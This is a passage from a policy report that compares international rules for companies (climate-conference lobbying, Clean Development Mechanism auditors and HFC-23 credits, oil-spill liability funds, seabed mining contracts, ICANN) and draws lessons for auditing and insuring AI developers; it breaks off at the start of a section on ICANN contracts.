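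Governments provide more of the access than the observer system does, and they face fewer questions about it. From COP30 on, the UN has expected participants from outside government, but not people on government badges, to disclose who is paying for them. The European Commission screens its own delegation for fossil fuel links, but Transparency International's *COP Talks* identified 63 delegates with such links in the COP30 delegations of nine EU member states. Gulati (2026), in *COP31*, reported the same organisation's finding that 19 percent of all national delegates at COP31 chose not to disclose their relationship with the government that had nominated them.

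### Attendance and influence

These counts measure attendance, and *COP31* (2026), a report on the Antalya figures in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, notes that attendance alone does not establish influence. The totals also do not closely match what the conferences decided. Dubai had the most lobbyists, yet it produced the first COP decision to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. Belém had fewer lobbyists, though they made up a larger share of participants, and its main decision did not mention fossil fuels.

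Company influence is still worth worrying about. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a company that persuades a single government may be able to block a text. Some governments own oil companies and have their own reason to block one. Company influence is better documented in domestic debates than at the conferences. An Exxon scientist warned the company's executives in 1977 that burning fossil fuels was heating the planet, and Exxon later paid groups to cast doubt on climate science in public, which excluding it from the conferences would not have prevented.

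Industry replies that the talks need companies' knowledge. An oil company representative in Belém, quoted anonymously in Down To Earth's *COP30*, said that nobody could solve the problem overnight and that it needed thorough discussion. In a statement, the business constituency (BINGO, 2022) offered governments "expert advice" and partnership. It also asked for more business people from developing countries, including on national delegations.

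The reply has some merit, because most of the fossil-linked delegates whom Transparency International found in EU delegations worked for utilities, banks and infrastructure firms, which would have to build and pay for a replacement energy system. But a government can get an engineer's advice without giving the engineer's employer an undeclared place on its delegation. Engineers on the ozone treaty's technical panel serve as individuals under conflict-of-interest rules, whereas climate observers represent their organisations and follow no comparable rule.

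Unlike the UN climate talks, the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty keeps tobacco companies out of its meetings. It also requires its parties to protect health policy from the industry. Campaigners want similar rules for the climate talks. Governments lost fairly little by excluding tobacco companies, because health ministries need almost nothing from them. They would lose much more by excluding AI developers, who hold most of the knowledge about their own systems.

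Including companies therefore creates a risk of regulatory capture that AI negotiators could probably reduce but not remove. The easiest precaution is to require all participants to disclose their interests, including those attending with government badges. Another is to separate giving technical advice from representing a company. Governments in the climate talks have done little of either. In November 2026, Transparency International complained in *COP31 begins with trust at stake as integrity safeguards remain missing* that the talks still lacked basic protection against conflicts of interest.

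### How a wind farm earned credits

Companies had a much more formal role in the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). A rich country could help meet its emissions limit by paying for cuts in a developing country, which had no limit. A project there earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. Many buyers were European companies, which used the credits in place of cuts of their own. A credit for a cut that never happened raised total emissions, because the buyer used it to emit an extra tonne.

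Suppose a company wants to build a wind farm in China. It first writes a design document, which sets out how much pollution the farm will prevent and how the company will measure it. If the farm generates 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, and generating each one from coal would have emitted 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the company can claim 80,000 credits a year (these figures are invented). The Chinese government has to approve the project.

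The company must also show that the farm is "additional", meaning nobody would have built it without the credits. A common way to show this is to compare the farm's expected return with the return investors normally demand, here 8 percent. Say the farm costs $60 million, runs for 20 years, sells power at $70 a megawatt-hour and costs $1.5 million a year to operate. Credits sell for $10.

| | Yearly income after running costs | Annual return |
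|---|---|---|
| Without credits | $5.5 million | 6.6% |
| With credits | $6.3 million | 8.4% |
| Without credits, if output is 10 percent higher | $6.2 million | 8.2% |

The farm is additional on the first two lines, since only the credits lift it over 8 percent. On the third line it would have gone ahead anyway. Whether the farm counts as additional therefore depends on a wind forecast that the company writes.

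Next, the company chooses and pays an auditor, which the treaty documents call a designated operational entity. The auditor checks the design, puts it out for public comment and asks the CDM Executive Board to register the project. The Kyoto parties elected the board's ten members. Once the farm is registered and built, the company records how much power the farm produces. An auditor, normally a different one if the project is large, verifies the records. The board then issues the credits and the company sells them.

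States kept ultimate control. The CDM Executive Board (2009) reported to each annual meeting of the Kyoto parties, which could give it instructions and formally designated the auditors it had accredited. The board had no legal authority over a wind company in China, but it did not need any, because only the board could issue the credits the company wanted. By 2016 it had registered almost 7,700 projects and issued more than 1.6 billion credits. The auditors were in a weaker position because the companies they judged paid their fees, and a strict auditor risked losing customers to competitors.

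### Suspending the auditors

The CDM Executive Board's main sanction against a bad auditor was suspension. In November 2008 inspectors spot-checked the Oslo office of DNV, a Norwegian firm that was among the largest auditors. The board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* describes five failings. Among them, DNV had no evidence that the experts it had named for the sampled projects contributed to the work, and an unqualified person had approved one verification. The board suspended the firm at the end of the month. Reuters' *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor* reported that DNV could no longer register projects or request credits for its clients.

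The CDM Executive Board suspended SGS United Kingdom next, on 11 September 2009. The firm's parent group had verified almost half of the emission cuts registered under the scheme, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009). The board had ordered a spot-check after noticing that the firm's papers on one project contradicted each other, although it did not think this had changed the number of credits. The board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of non-conformities and identified corrective actions* lists six failings, which resemble DNV's. For example, SGS's internal reviewers had missed mistakes in draft reports, and the firm had approved staff for technical work without proof of relevant experience.

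In March 2010 the CDM Executive Board suspended the German firm TÜV SÜD, which had given some projects a positive opinion while doubting that they were additional. The firm had also treated three months' work in a technical field as enough experience. Of the suspensions, this one bears most directly on who pays the auditor. In its *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the suspension*, the board doubted that the firm could give a sound opinion free of "undue pressure", though it did not say where the pressure came from.

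Suspension did not put the auditors out of business. TÜV SÜD could continue much of its work under existing contracts and had six months to correct its faults. Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* noted that DNV and SGS were already operating again when TÜV SÜD was suspended. A market analyst told the outlet that the UN's backlog of credits was large enough for other auditors' projects to fill the gap.

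The board also had to consider how suspending an auditor would affect honest developers. In 2008 it had accredited three auditors or fewer for some types of project, so a suspension could delay their projects for months. The CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009) says that the shortage had ended by September 2009, after the board accredited more firms, and that developers would still have a choice if one or two auditors were suspended.

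In the same report the panel considered having the board hire the auditors itself, but recommended that developers go on hiring their own. It accepted that the change would remove the temptation to please the developer. But it noted that auditors could not plan their staffing without knowing how much work they would get, and that the board might appoint a firm without knowing of its other ties to the project. The board could also face lawsuits over an auditor's mistakes and disputes over who got which job, and somebody would have to work out how to pay the auditors. The panel proposed one tighter rule, that no firm should audit a client for which it or a related company had done other kinds of work.

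Most of these objections are administrative, and a levy on developers combined with a published rota of auditors would have addressed several of them. The objection about liability is harder to answer. The panel gave little weight to the drawbacks of the existing arrangement, and the TÜV SÜD case arose six months later.

### Paying factories for waste gas

The CDM's most notorious credits came from destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant factories. The rules then counted a tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Global Issues' *Business Lobby Resists Ban on ‘Perverse’ Emissions* (2011) reported that destroying the gas cost about 25 cents per credit, while credits sold in Europe for at least $19. Burning one tonne therefore cost about $2,900 and brought in more than $222,000. A factory whose waste gas equalled 3 percent of its refrigerant output would have earned about $6,700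 in credits per tonne of refrigerant, probably several times the refrigerant's sale price.

Factories had an incentive to produce more of the waste gas HFC-23 because they could claim credits for burning it. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from registered projects and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it. Auditors could not have caught this by checking more carefully that the gas was burned, because the factories did burn it. The fault lay in the crediting method, which used each factory's own level of waste as the baseline.

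The board suspended the method in 2010 and then put off revising it, according to CDM Watch's *HFC-23 update* (2011). The stricter version did not apply to projects partway through a crediting period. EIA objected in *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue* that existing projects would keep earning credits under the old rules. The European Union closed its carbon market to these credits from May 2013, which removed their main buyers.

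Clifford Mahlung, a Jamaican official who had chaired the mechanism's board, had a point when he said in Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* that without the credits all of the HFC-23 would go into the atmosphere. The net damage is uncertain because the method also failed to credit some genuine reductions, which may have nearly offset the excess credits. But governments could have ordered the factories to burn the gas for a tiny fraction of what buyers paid for the credits.

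### How many projects were additional

The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, led the most thorough review of the scheme, for the European Commission. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016) concluded that 85 percent of the projects it covered had a low likelihood of producing emission cuts that were both additional and not overestimated. The same was true of 73 percent of the credits that projects could supply between 2013 and 2020. Only 2 percent of projects, with 7 percent of the credits, had a high likelihood of meeting both conditions.

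They started from the 7,418 projects that the board had registered by January 2014. To see how developers and auditors had applied the three main tests of additionality, they drew a random sample of 30 projects for each test, spread across countries, technologies, sizes and dates, and read the documents. Then they examined 12 types of project. For each type, they asked how much credits affected its profits, whether companies were already building such projects without credits, and whether the formula for counting credits was too generous. They rated each type and added up the projects.

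The 85 percent figure rests on judgements about whole types of project, not on inspections of each one. The two types that matter most are wind and hydropower, which made up 4,372 of the roughly 5,650 projects covered. The study gave both a low rating because, as in the wind farm example, credits brought in little compared with the cost of building, and many countries already subsidised renewable power. Someone who thinks that, say, half of Chinese wind farms were built only because of the credits would reach a much lower figure. Carbon Mechanisms, a German information service on carbon markets, reported criticism of the study. But so few projects earned the top rating that the study would have to be badly wrong for the scheme as a whole to be sound.

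By then the reformed HFC-23 projects were among the few with a high rating. A factory has no reason to burn waste gas unless somebody pays or orders it to, so those cuts were clearly additional. The new method had also removed the reward for making extra waste.

Better auditors could not have fixed the remaining problems. Cames and colleagues traced these to the additionality test itself, which asks what a company would have done without credits, and to developers knowing far more about their own finances than any regulator does. They found that the scheme's overall quality had, if anything, got worse even as the board improved many of its standards, partly because developers moved into types of project whose additionality was harder to establish.

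The Paris Agreement replaced the CDM with a new crediting mechanism under Article 6.4 and changed host countries' incentives. Under Kyoto, developing countries had no emissions targets, so they lost nothing when their companies sold worthless credits. Now they have targets. If another country counts a credit towards its own target, the seller's government must add those tonnes back to its reported emissions, so a worthless credit leaves it with more to cut elsewhere. Cames and colleagues expected this to make governments with ambitious targets careful about what they sold, but feared that most credits would come from countries with weak targets or from sources that the targets did not cover.

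The detailed rules that governments agreed in Glasgow in 2021 require projects to set their baselines below business-as-usual emissions. They also let countries count some old CDM credits towards their first Paris targets. Project developers still choose and pay their own auditors.

### Promises without a regulator

Companies can make public climate pledges even if they sell no carbon credits. Since 2014 the UN has kept an online register, now called the Global Climate Action portal, that lists pledges by thousands of companies, investors, cities and regions. An entry creates no legal duty, and the UN does not audit each company before listing it.

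In 2022 a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General and led by the former Canadian environment minister Catherine McKenna published *Integrity Matters*, a report on claims to be heading for "net zero", meaning that a company removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The group said companies should not make this claim if they invest in new fossil fuel supply, buy cheap credits instead of cutting their own emissions, or lobby against climate policy. It asked for independently verified yearly progress reports and urged governments to turn the voluntary standards into regulation, starting with large companies. The International Court of Justice has since held that states must regulate private emitters.

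Few people check whether companies meet their climate pledges when they fall due. The accounting researchers Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies whose emission targets ended in 2020. Eighty-eight of them (9 percent) missed the target, and 320 (31 percent) stopped mentioning it. Investors and the press did not noticeably react to the missed targets. The other 60 percent reported success, which counts in favour of pledges, though a company that sets its own target can choose an easy one.

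Banks made the most ambitious joint promise. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, and its members pledged to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40 percent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

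Banks began to leave the alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that restrict trade. The alliance gave its members more flexibility in April 2025, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), but banks kept leaving. On 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that its remaining members had voted to end it immediately. Any bank can still use its guidance on setting targets. ESG Dive (2025) reported that a similar group for asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left.

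The alliance had nothing like the ozone treaty's trade ban, so a bank that left lost little more than a membership logo, and it escaped a political fight. According to Kick Big Polluters Out, the 30 large banks at COP31 provided nearly $95 billion more in fossil fuel finance in 2025 than in 2023. Several of them, including Citigroup, HSBC and Barclays, had belonged to the alliance.

AI developers that jointly promised to limit what they build could expect the same accusation of collusion. A national law that imposed the same limits on every developer would largely avoid it, because each company would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with its rivals.

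### Auditing an AI developer that pays the bill

Several proposals for AI rely on third-party auditors, and six American companies have promised to hire some under the White House accord of September 2026. If each developer picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will be the same as the CDM's. The CDM's record suggests that paying auditors this way is a problem, but only one of several. One of the three suspensions was for approving projects the auditor doubted, and the others were for poor records and underqualified staff.

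A regulator could assign auditors to AI developers more easily than the CDM board could have assigned them to thousands of wind farms and dams. There are so few frontier developers that a fee on each could pay for the work. But hidden ties, which worried the CDM panel, would be a more serious problem. People able to test the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them, or hope to, and they depend on those companies for access.

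The number of auditors also matters, because the CDM board could threaten to suspend a firm much more credibly once others could take over its work. If only two or three organisations can examine a frontier model, a government that suspends one of them may have to choose between delaying releases and letting companies release models unexamined.

Auditors also need to be given questions they can answer. Carbon-credit auditors could confirm how much power a wind farm had produced, but not what its owner would have done without credits. Similarly, an AI auditor can confirm that a developer ran a particular test on a model before releasing it, or that the developer's security matches its description. But the auditor could only forecast whether the model will ever help someone carry out an attack, and most of the evidence would come from the developer. It would be safer for auditors to certify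 the facts and for a public authority to make the forecast and be accountable for it.

The HFC-23 case shows the risk of rewarding measured improvement. If a regulator gave developers credit for each dangerous behaviour they removed before release, a developer that began with a worse model would have more to remove and would score better, and an honest auditor would confirm every figure. A fixed limit, the same for every developer, would avoid this flaw, and the reformed HFC-23 method worked on a similar principle.

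Finally, the board's decisions mattered because a project could not earn credits without an accredited auditor's signature. An AI auditor's refusal to sign will matter to a developer only if the developer needs the signature for something, such as getting a government's permission to sell its model in a large market.

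## Oil spills and seabed mining: treaties that place duties on companies

Two sets of rules for the sea place duties on companies more directly than the ozone and climate treaties, which leave each government to decide what its companies must do. The oil-spill conventions specify which company pays when a tanker spills oil and which other companies cover any shortfall. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets companies work on the deep seabed only under contract to an international body, and gives them a court where they can enforce it.

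### The shipowner's share

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and lost about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. The ship was registered in Liberia, owned by a Bermudan company and chartered by BP, and no treaty settled who should pay. Britain and France recovered a total of £3 million, but only after tracking down a sister ship and having it arrested in Singapore.

Governments responded with a convention on civil liability in 1969 and replaced it with a stronger version in 1992. Both make the ship's registered owner strictly liable, so victims must prove that the oil caused their loss but need not prove that anyone was careless. The owner escapes liability only in a few cases, such as an act of war or a spill caused entirely by sabotage. Under the 1992 version, victims cannot instead sue the crew, the pilot or the company that hired the ship, unless that person or company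 caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. This rule, which lawyers call channelling, gives victims one obvious defendant and protects individual employees from financial ruin.

In return, the owner's liability has a cap that rises with the size of the ship. The convention sets it in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth roughly $1.40. The cap is now 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus 631 SDR for each further ton, to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR. Under the 1969 convention, an owner lost the cap if the spill was the owner's own fault. The 1992 convention raised the cap but made it much harder to remove. A victim now has to show that the owner meant to cause the damage, or was reckless and knew that it would probably happen.

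The cap makes insurance possible, because an insurer can work out the most it will have to pay. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance up to the cap and carry a certificate to prove it. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which matters because many tankers belong to companies that own a single ship and have nothing left once it sinks. Governments that have joined the convention must also turn away tankers without insurance, even those registered in a country that has not joined, so a shipowner gains little by registering a ship elsewhere.

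The certificate is useful only if the insurer behind it can pay claims. Most large tankers have cover from the International Group, an association of mutual insurers run by shipowners. Some tankers, including many that carry oil under sanctions, rely on little-known insurers. At a meeting in November 2023, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023), officials reminded governments of their duty to check the finances of any insurer outside the group. The Russian delegate replied that states imposing sanctions could hardly complain about a pollution risk that the sanctions had created.

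### The oil companies' share

When the shipowner's liability limit is too low to cover all claims, victims can claim compensation from the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which governments manage and the oil industry finances. The main one, the 1992 Fund, had 122 member states in late 2025. Any company or other entity that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute (IOPC Funds, 2025). Governments report how much oil each company received, and the companies pay the IOPC Funds directly.

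In round figures, if the 1992 Fund needs £20 million and companies reported receiving 1.5 billion tonnes of oil, the levy is about 1.3 pence a tonne, and a refiner that received 10 million tonnes pays about £133,000. The duty to pay depends on national law. In the United Kingdom, *Part VI Prevention of Pollution* of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 makes the importer liable for contributions and treats a group of companies as one person, so an oil company cannot avoid paying by dividing its imports among subsidiaries.

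The levy depends only on tonnage, so careful and careless companies pay at the same rate. After the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999, however, French judges held that the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, had been reckless in vetting it. They ordered Total to pay damages despite the channelling rule.

Industry set up its own compensation schemes before governments finished theirs. In 1969 tanker owners created TOVALOP, a voluntary agreement to pay for clean-up, and in 1971 oil companies added CRISTAL, a contract that provided further compensation. These schemes covered spills in countries that had not yet ratified the conventions, and the companies ended them in 1997, once the 1992 conventions were in force. Their history suggests that voluntary pledges can provide temporary cover while governments ratify a treaty, at least when companies expect the treaty to come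 into force.

Under two later agreements, STOPIA and TOPIA, shipowners share costs with oil companies by repaying part of what the funds spend on some spills. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports that owners had entered 7,814 ships in STOPIA, which covers small tankers. Shipowners and oil companies have agreed to correct the balance if a review in 2026 shows that either side has borne more than 60 percent of the total cost of claims.

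### The Prestige

The limits on the system became clear in November 2002, when the tanker Prestige broke in two off north-west Spain and lost about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship measured 42,820 gross tons. Under the limits of the time, which were 3 million SDR plus 420 SDR for each ton above 5,000, the owner's cap was:

3,000,000 + 420 × 37,820 = 18.9 million SDR, or about €22.8 million

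The owner's insurer paid this amount into a Spanish court, and the 1992 Fund was responsible for further claims up to its own limit. The table gives running totals in SDR, along with the limits that would apply to the same ship today.

| Who pays | 2002 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's insurer | 18.9 million | 28.4 million |
| Oil companies, through the 1992 Fund | 135 million | 203 million |
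| Oil companies, through the Supplementary Fund | did not exist | 750 million |

The 135 million SDR was worth about €171.5 million. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court put the losses at about €1.4 billion, so the two layers together covered roughly 12 percent. The 1992 Fund recognized early that claims would far exceed its ceiling, and initially paid claimants only 15 percent of their assessed losses. Spanish courts also held the insurer liable up to the $1 billion limit of its policy, far above the convention's cap, and the insurer contested this in the English courts for years.

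Governments created the Supplementary Fund in 2003. Its ceiling of about €900 million would roughly cover the part of the Spanish award for clean-up, lost income and similar losses. It would not cover the remaining €550 million or so for environmental and moral damage, because the conventions provide compensation for restoring nature and for lost profits, but not for the harm to nature itself. Only 33 states have joined the Supplementary Fund, although any member of the 1992 Fund could.

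### Contracts for the seabed

The Law of the Sea convention makes the seabed beyond national waters, which it calls the Area, the "common heritage" of humankind. No state or company can own it or its minerals, which include potato-sized nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The International Seabed Authority, which opened in Jamaica in 1994, acts on everyone's behalf and has 171 member states plus the EU.

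A company that wants to explore the Area first needs a sponsoring state that has joined the convention. The company or its controlling owners must hold that state's nationality. The company then submits a plan of work, which the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, reviews and the Council, a body of 36 states, approves. The company signs a contract, usually for 15 years, that gives it the exclusive right to explore one area. It must follow the Authority's rules and report on its work. The Authority can fine the company, or suspend or end its contract, for serious breaches.

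By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has not authorised any commercial mining, because governments have yet to agree on the rules. The talks will continue into 2027, and more than 45 states want a moratorium until scientists understand the damage mining would do (dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau*, 2026).

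### What the sponsor owes

Sponsorship divides responsibility between a company and a state that may be much weaker. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and worried that it might not be able to pay for an accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority's Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, what responsibilities a sponsoring state has.

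In its advisory opinion of February 2011, the Chamber found that a sponsoring state has a due diligence duty to make its contractor comply. The state must pass laws and supervise the company, since a private contract is not enough. It also has duties of its own, such as taking precautions where the science is uncertain and making sure the company assesses environmental effects in advance. The judges applied the same standard to rich and poor states because they feared that companies would otherwise set up in "sponsoring States of convenience" with lax rules. However, developing countries that lack the capacity to meet the full precautionary duty may follow a less strict version.

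The sponsoring state faces less liability than Nauru had feared. It pays only if it failed in one of its duties and that failure led to the damage. If the state met its duties and the company goes bankrupt, nobody pays for the damage. The Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund to fill it. Oil-spill victims have had such a fund, paid for by the industry, since the 1970s.

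Companies also have unusual access to the Chamber. A seabed contractor can sue the Authority there, and the Authority can sue the contractor, neither of which is possible in the International Court of Justice. Campaign groups have no equivalent right. When Greenpeace and WWF sent a joint statement in the 2011 proceedings, the Chamber put it on its website but left it out of the case file.

### The Metals Company looks elsewhere

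The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention. A 1980 US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issue permits to mine the international seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up those permits. Days later The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of NORI and of a similar company that Tonga sponsors, applied for permits through an American subsidiary.

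Only American citizens and companies can get a permit under the 1980 law, so The Metals Company needed only the subsidiary to qualify. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 NOAA allowed companies to apply for exploration and mining together, and that a day later the subsidiary enlarged its mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Parts of the enlarged area overlap with areas where its sister companies hold contracts with the Authority.

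The Authority objected that no state may permit mining in the Area outside the convention. In July 2025 its Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their duty to respect the international system. All 21 contractors, including NORI, replied that they had nothing to report. In March 2026 the Legal and Technical Commission sent NORI further questions, including whether it had helped anyone take seabed minerals outside the convention and whether it had shared its exploration data.

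NORI asked for the legal basis of these questions without answering their substance. In June, it and its Tongan sister company sued the Authority, alleging unfair treatment. These were the first disputes brought before the Chamber since the convention took effect in 1994. Nauru's vice-president spoke in support of NORI, although the Authority had asked the judges not to hear him at that stage.

On 18 July 2026 the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, so that NORI could answer them properly (ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). It refused to suspend the inquiry. Nauru's government called the order a decision in favour of NORI, while the Authority declared that the inquiry "remains in effect" (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the main effect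 of the interim order to be that contractors can challenge the Authority's procedures during an investigation, before it has decided anything (*ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case*, 2026).

Two days after the order, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, according to PINA (2026). The extension does not clear the company, because the Authority had promised the judges to keep that decision separate from the inquiry. But the contract was the Authority's main source of power over NORI, and the Authority extended it before the inquiry was finished. At the same session, the Authority gave mining companies provisional observer status, which WWF called the wrong signal at the wrong time.

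The Metals Company has waited longer than it hoped for an American permit to mine the seabed. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) gives mid-December as the date for a decision on the application. According to the company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), NOAA will decide by then whether to certify that the company has the money, the technology and an adequate plan. An environmental review follows, and the chief executive expects the permit by about November 2027. Conservation groups have already sued over NOAA's certification of a separate exploration application. Three other companies have applied to explore the same part of the Pacific.

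Leaving the international system has so far done The Metals Company little harm. The seabed regime has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's trade ban, but it forbids its members to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the convention. This could matter because the company depends on firms in member states. It plans to collect the nodules with Allseas, a Swiss-based offshore contractor, and may process the first of them at a plant in Japan. The Swiss or Japanese government could make the American permit much less valuable. NORI's effort to keep its contract suggests that the company still wants the Authority's recognition, perhaps in case a later American president withdraws support.

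### A liability convention for AI

An international licence for AI developers would be easier to avoid than a seabed contract, because American companies would already be outside the system if their government refused to join, without setting up a new subsidiary. A liability convention would require less agreement between governments, since they would not have to decide together which models are safe. Nobody has negotiated one for AI, and most published proposals concern national law. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses. The European Commission instead proposed a directive in 2022 that would mainly have made it easier for victims to prove fault, and withdrew it in 2025 for lack of agreement. If EU members could not agree on this weaker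 rule, a global convention would be much harder to agree on.

The proposal closest to the oil model is in a 2024 paper by Cristian Trout, which draws on the treatment of nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced AI models would be strictly liable for the worst accidents, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable for those accidents. For weapons, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that states, rather than manufacturers, should pay for serious harm by their autonomous systems, even when no person is at fault.

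To cover AI companies, insurers would need to be able to price the risk. They can do this for tankers because they have decades of records on thousands of similar ships, and a single cause rarely sinks several at once. Serious AI accidents are few, and one flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at the same time. In July 2024 an ordinary software error in an update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, about five times the ceiling of the Supplementary Fund. A cap on liability would limit what insurers had to pay, but it would leave most of a loss that large with the victims.

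The convention would also need to pick one liable party. Where a developer runs a model on its own servers and sells access, it can monitor use, withdraw the model and buy insurance, so it is the natural counterpart of the shipowner. The developer of an open-weight model controls none of this after release, and others may alter the model before it does harm. That developer is more like a shipbuilder, whom the oil conventions do not make liable. But the person running the model may be untraceable or too poor to pay damages, and victims would then have no practical way to get compensation.

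It would be a mistake for an AI treaty to copy the oil conventions' exception for sabotage, because many of the AI harms that governments fear most are deliberate, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital's computers. The exception would free the developer from paying for most of these harms. A fund could cover them instead. The 1992 Fund pays when the tanker's owner has a valid defence, and even when nobody can identify the tanker, if the claimant shows that the oil came from one. An AI fund could pay when investigators can show that an AI system was involved but not whose it was. Developers could contribute in proportion to the computing power they use. Governments could measure this roughly as well as tonnes of oil if they required developers to report it.

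Courts can calculate a hospital's lost income and repair costs, but they would struggle to value the harm from AI-generated lies that may have swung an election, just as Spanish courts struggled to value the environmental damage from the Prestige oil spill. A convention would probably have to exclude such harms or set a fixed sum for each.

### Losses larger than any fund

The main objection to relying on liability is that the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed any cap, fund or company's assets. If the catastrophe killed a large part of humanity, there might be no court to hear the claims. Damage has already exceeded the required cover in a smaller disaster, the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japanese law required ¥120 billion of cover for a plant like this, but compensation has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the state had to lend the operator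 the money.

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that compensation would fail in such cases, and in a 2024 paper proposes charging developers for the risk beforehand, through punitive damages in smaller accidents. Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same flaw. If courts add $10 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the developer would pay an extra $1 billion on average, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on avoiding the flaw.

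The calculation works only if a court can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree about such chances by factors of a hundred or more. The extra damages would also have to be uncapped, whereas insurers cover tankers because liability for spills is capped. In a second paper, Trout proposes that the state insure developers against the largest losses and charge each a fee based on its risk, which the state would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. This gets around private insurers' reluctance but still depends on the same uncertain estimates, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow would be under pressure to set the fee low.

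A convention could reasonably cover accidents up to some tens of billions of dollars, and leave the prevention of larger ones to safety rules and limits on what developers may build. It would also need a way to reach developers in countries that stayed out. The best precedent is the oil conventions' rule about ports. The United States never joined the 1992 conventions, but an American-owned tanker still needs a certificate to unload in Rotterdam. Governments could similarly require proof of insurance from any company selling access to an advanced model in their market, wherever it trained the model. That would reach the large commercial developers, who want foreign customers, but would do little about open-weight models.

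## Internet addresses: ICANN's contracts with companies

The International Seabed Authority can set terms for mining companies because governments created it by treaty. Companies all over the world accept the terms of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) without a treaty. ICANN is a private non-profit, founded in California in 1998, that keeps the master list of the endings a web address can have, such as .com and .org. A company must sign a contract with ICANN to run one of the general-purpose endings or to sell addresses under it.

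### One list of names

Computers on the internet use numbers to reach each other, and the domain name system turns the names people type into those numbers. When someone visits www.example.org, their device sends the name to a resolver, a lookup computer that their internet provider usually runs. The resolver sends a request to a root server, which replies with the location of the .org servers. The resolver then sends a request to a .org server, which replies with the location of the server that holds the records for example.org. The resolver gets the number from that server.

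Every search starts from the root, a short file that lists each ending (top-level domain) and the computers that hold its records. ICANN decides what goes into the file but does not control all the machines that publish it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Revisit of the Domain Name System After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), independent organisations run twelve of the thirteen root servers, which had more than 1,500 copies worldwide.

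Anyone can publish a rival list of domain endings, and a few people have. But if two lists gave .shop to different companies, the same address would lead to different websites depending on the visitor's resolver. Almost every resolver therefore uses ICANN's list, and a company whose ending appears only on a rival list gets hardly any visitors. ICANN would lose its power over companies if resolvers switched to a different list.

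### How a contract reaches a website owner

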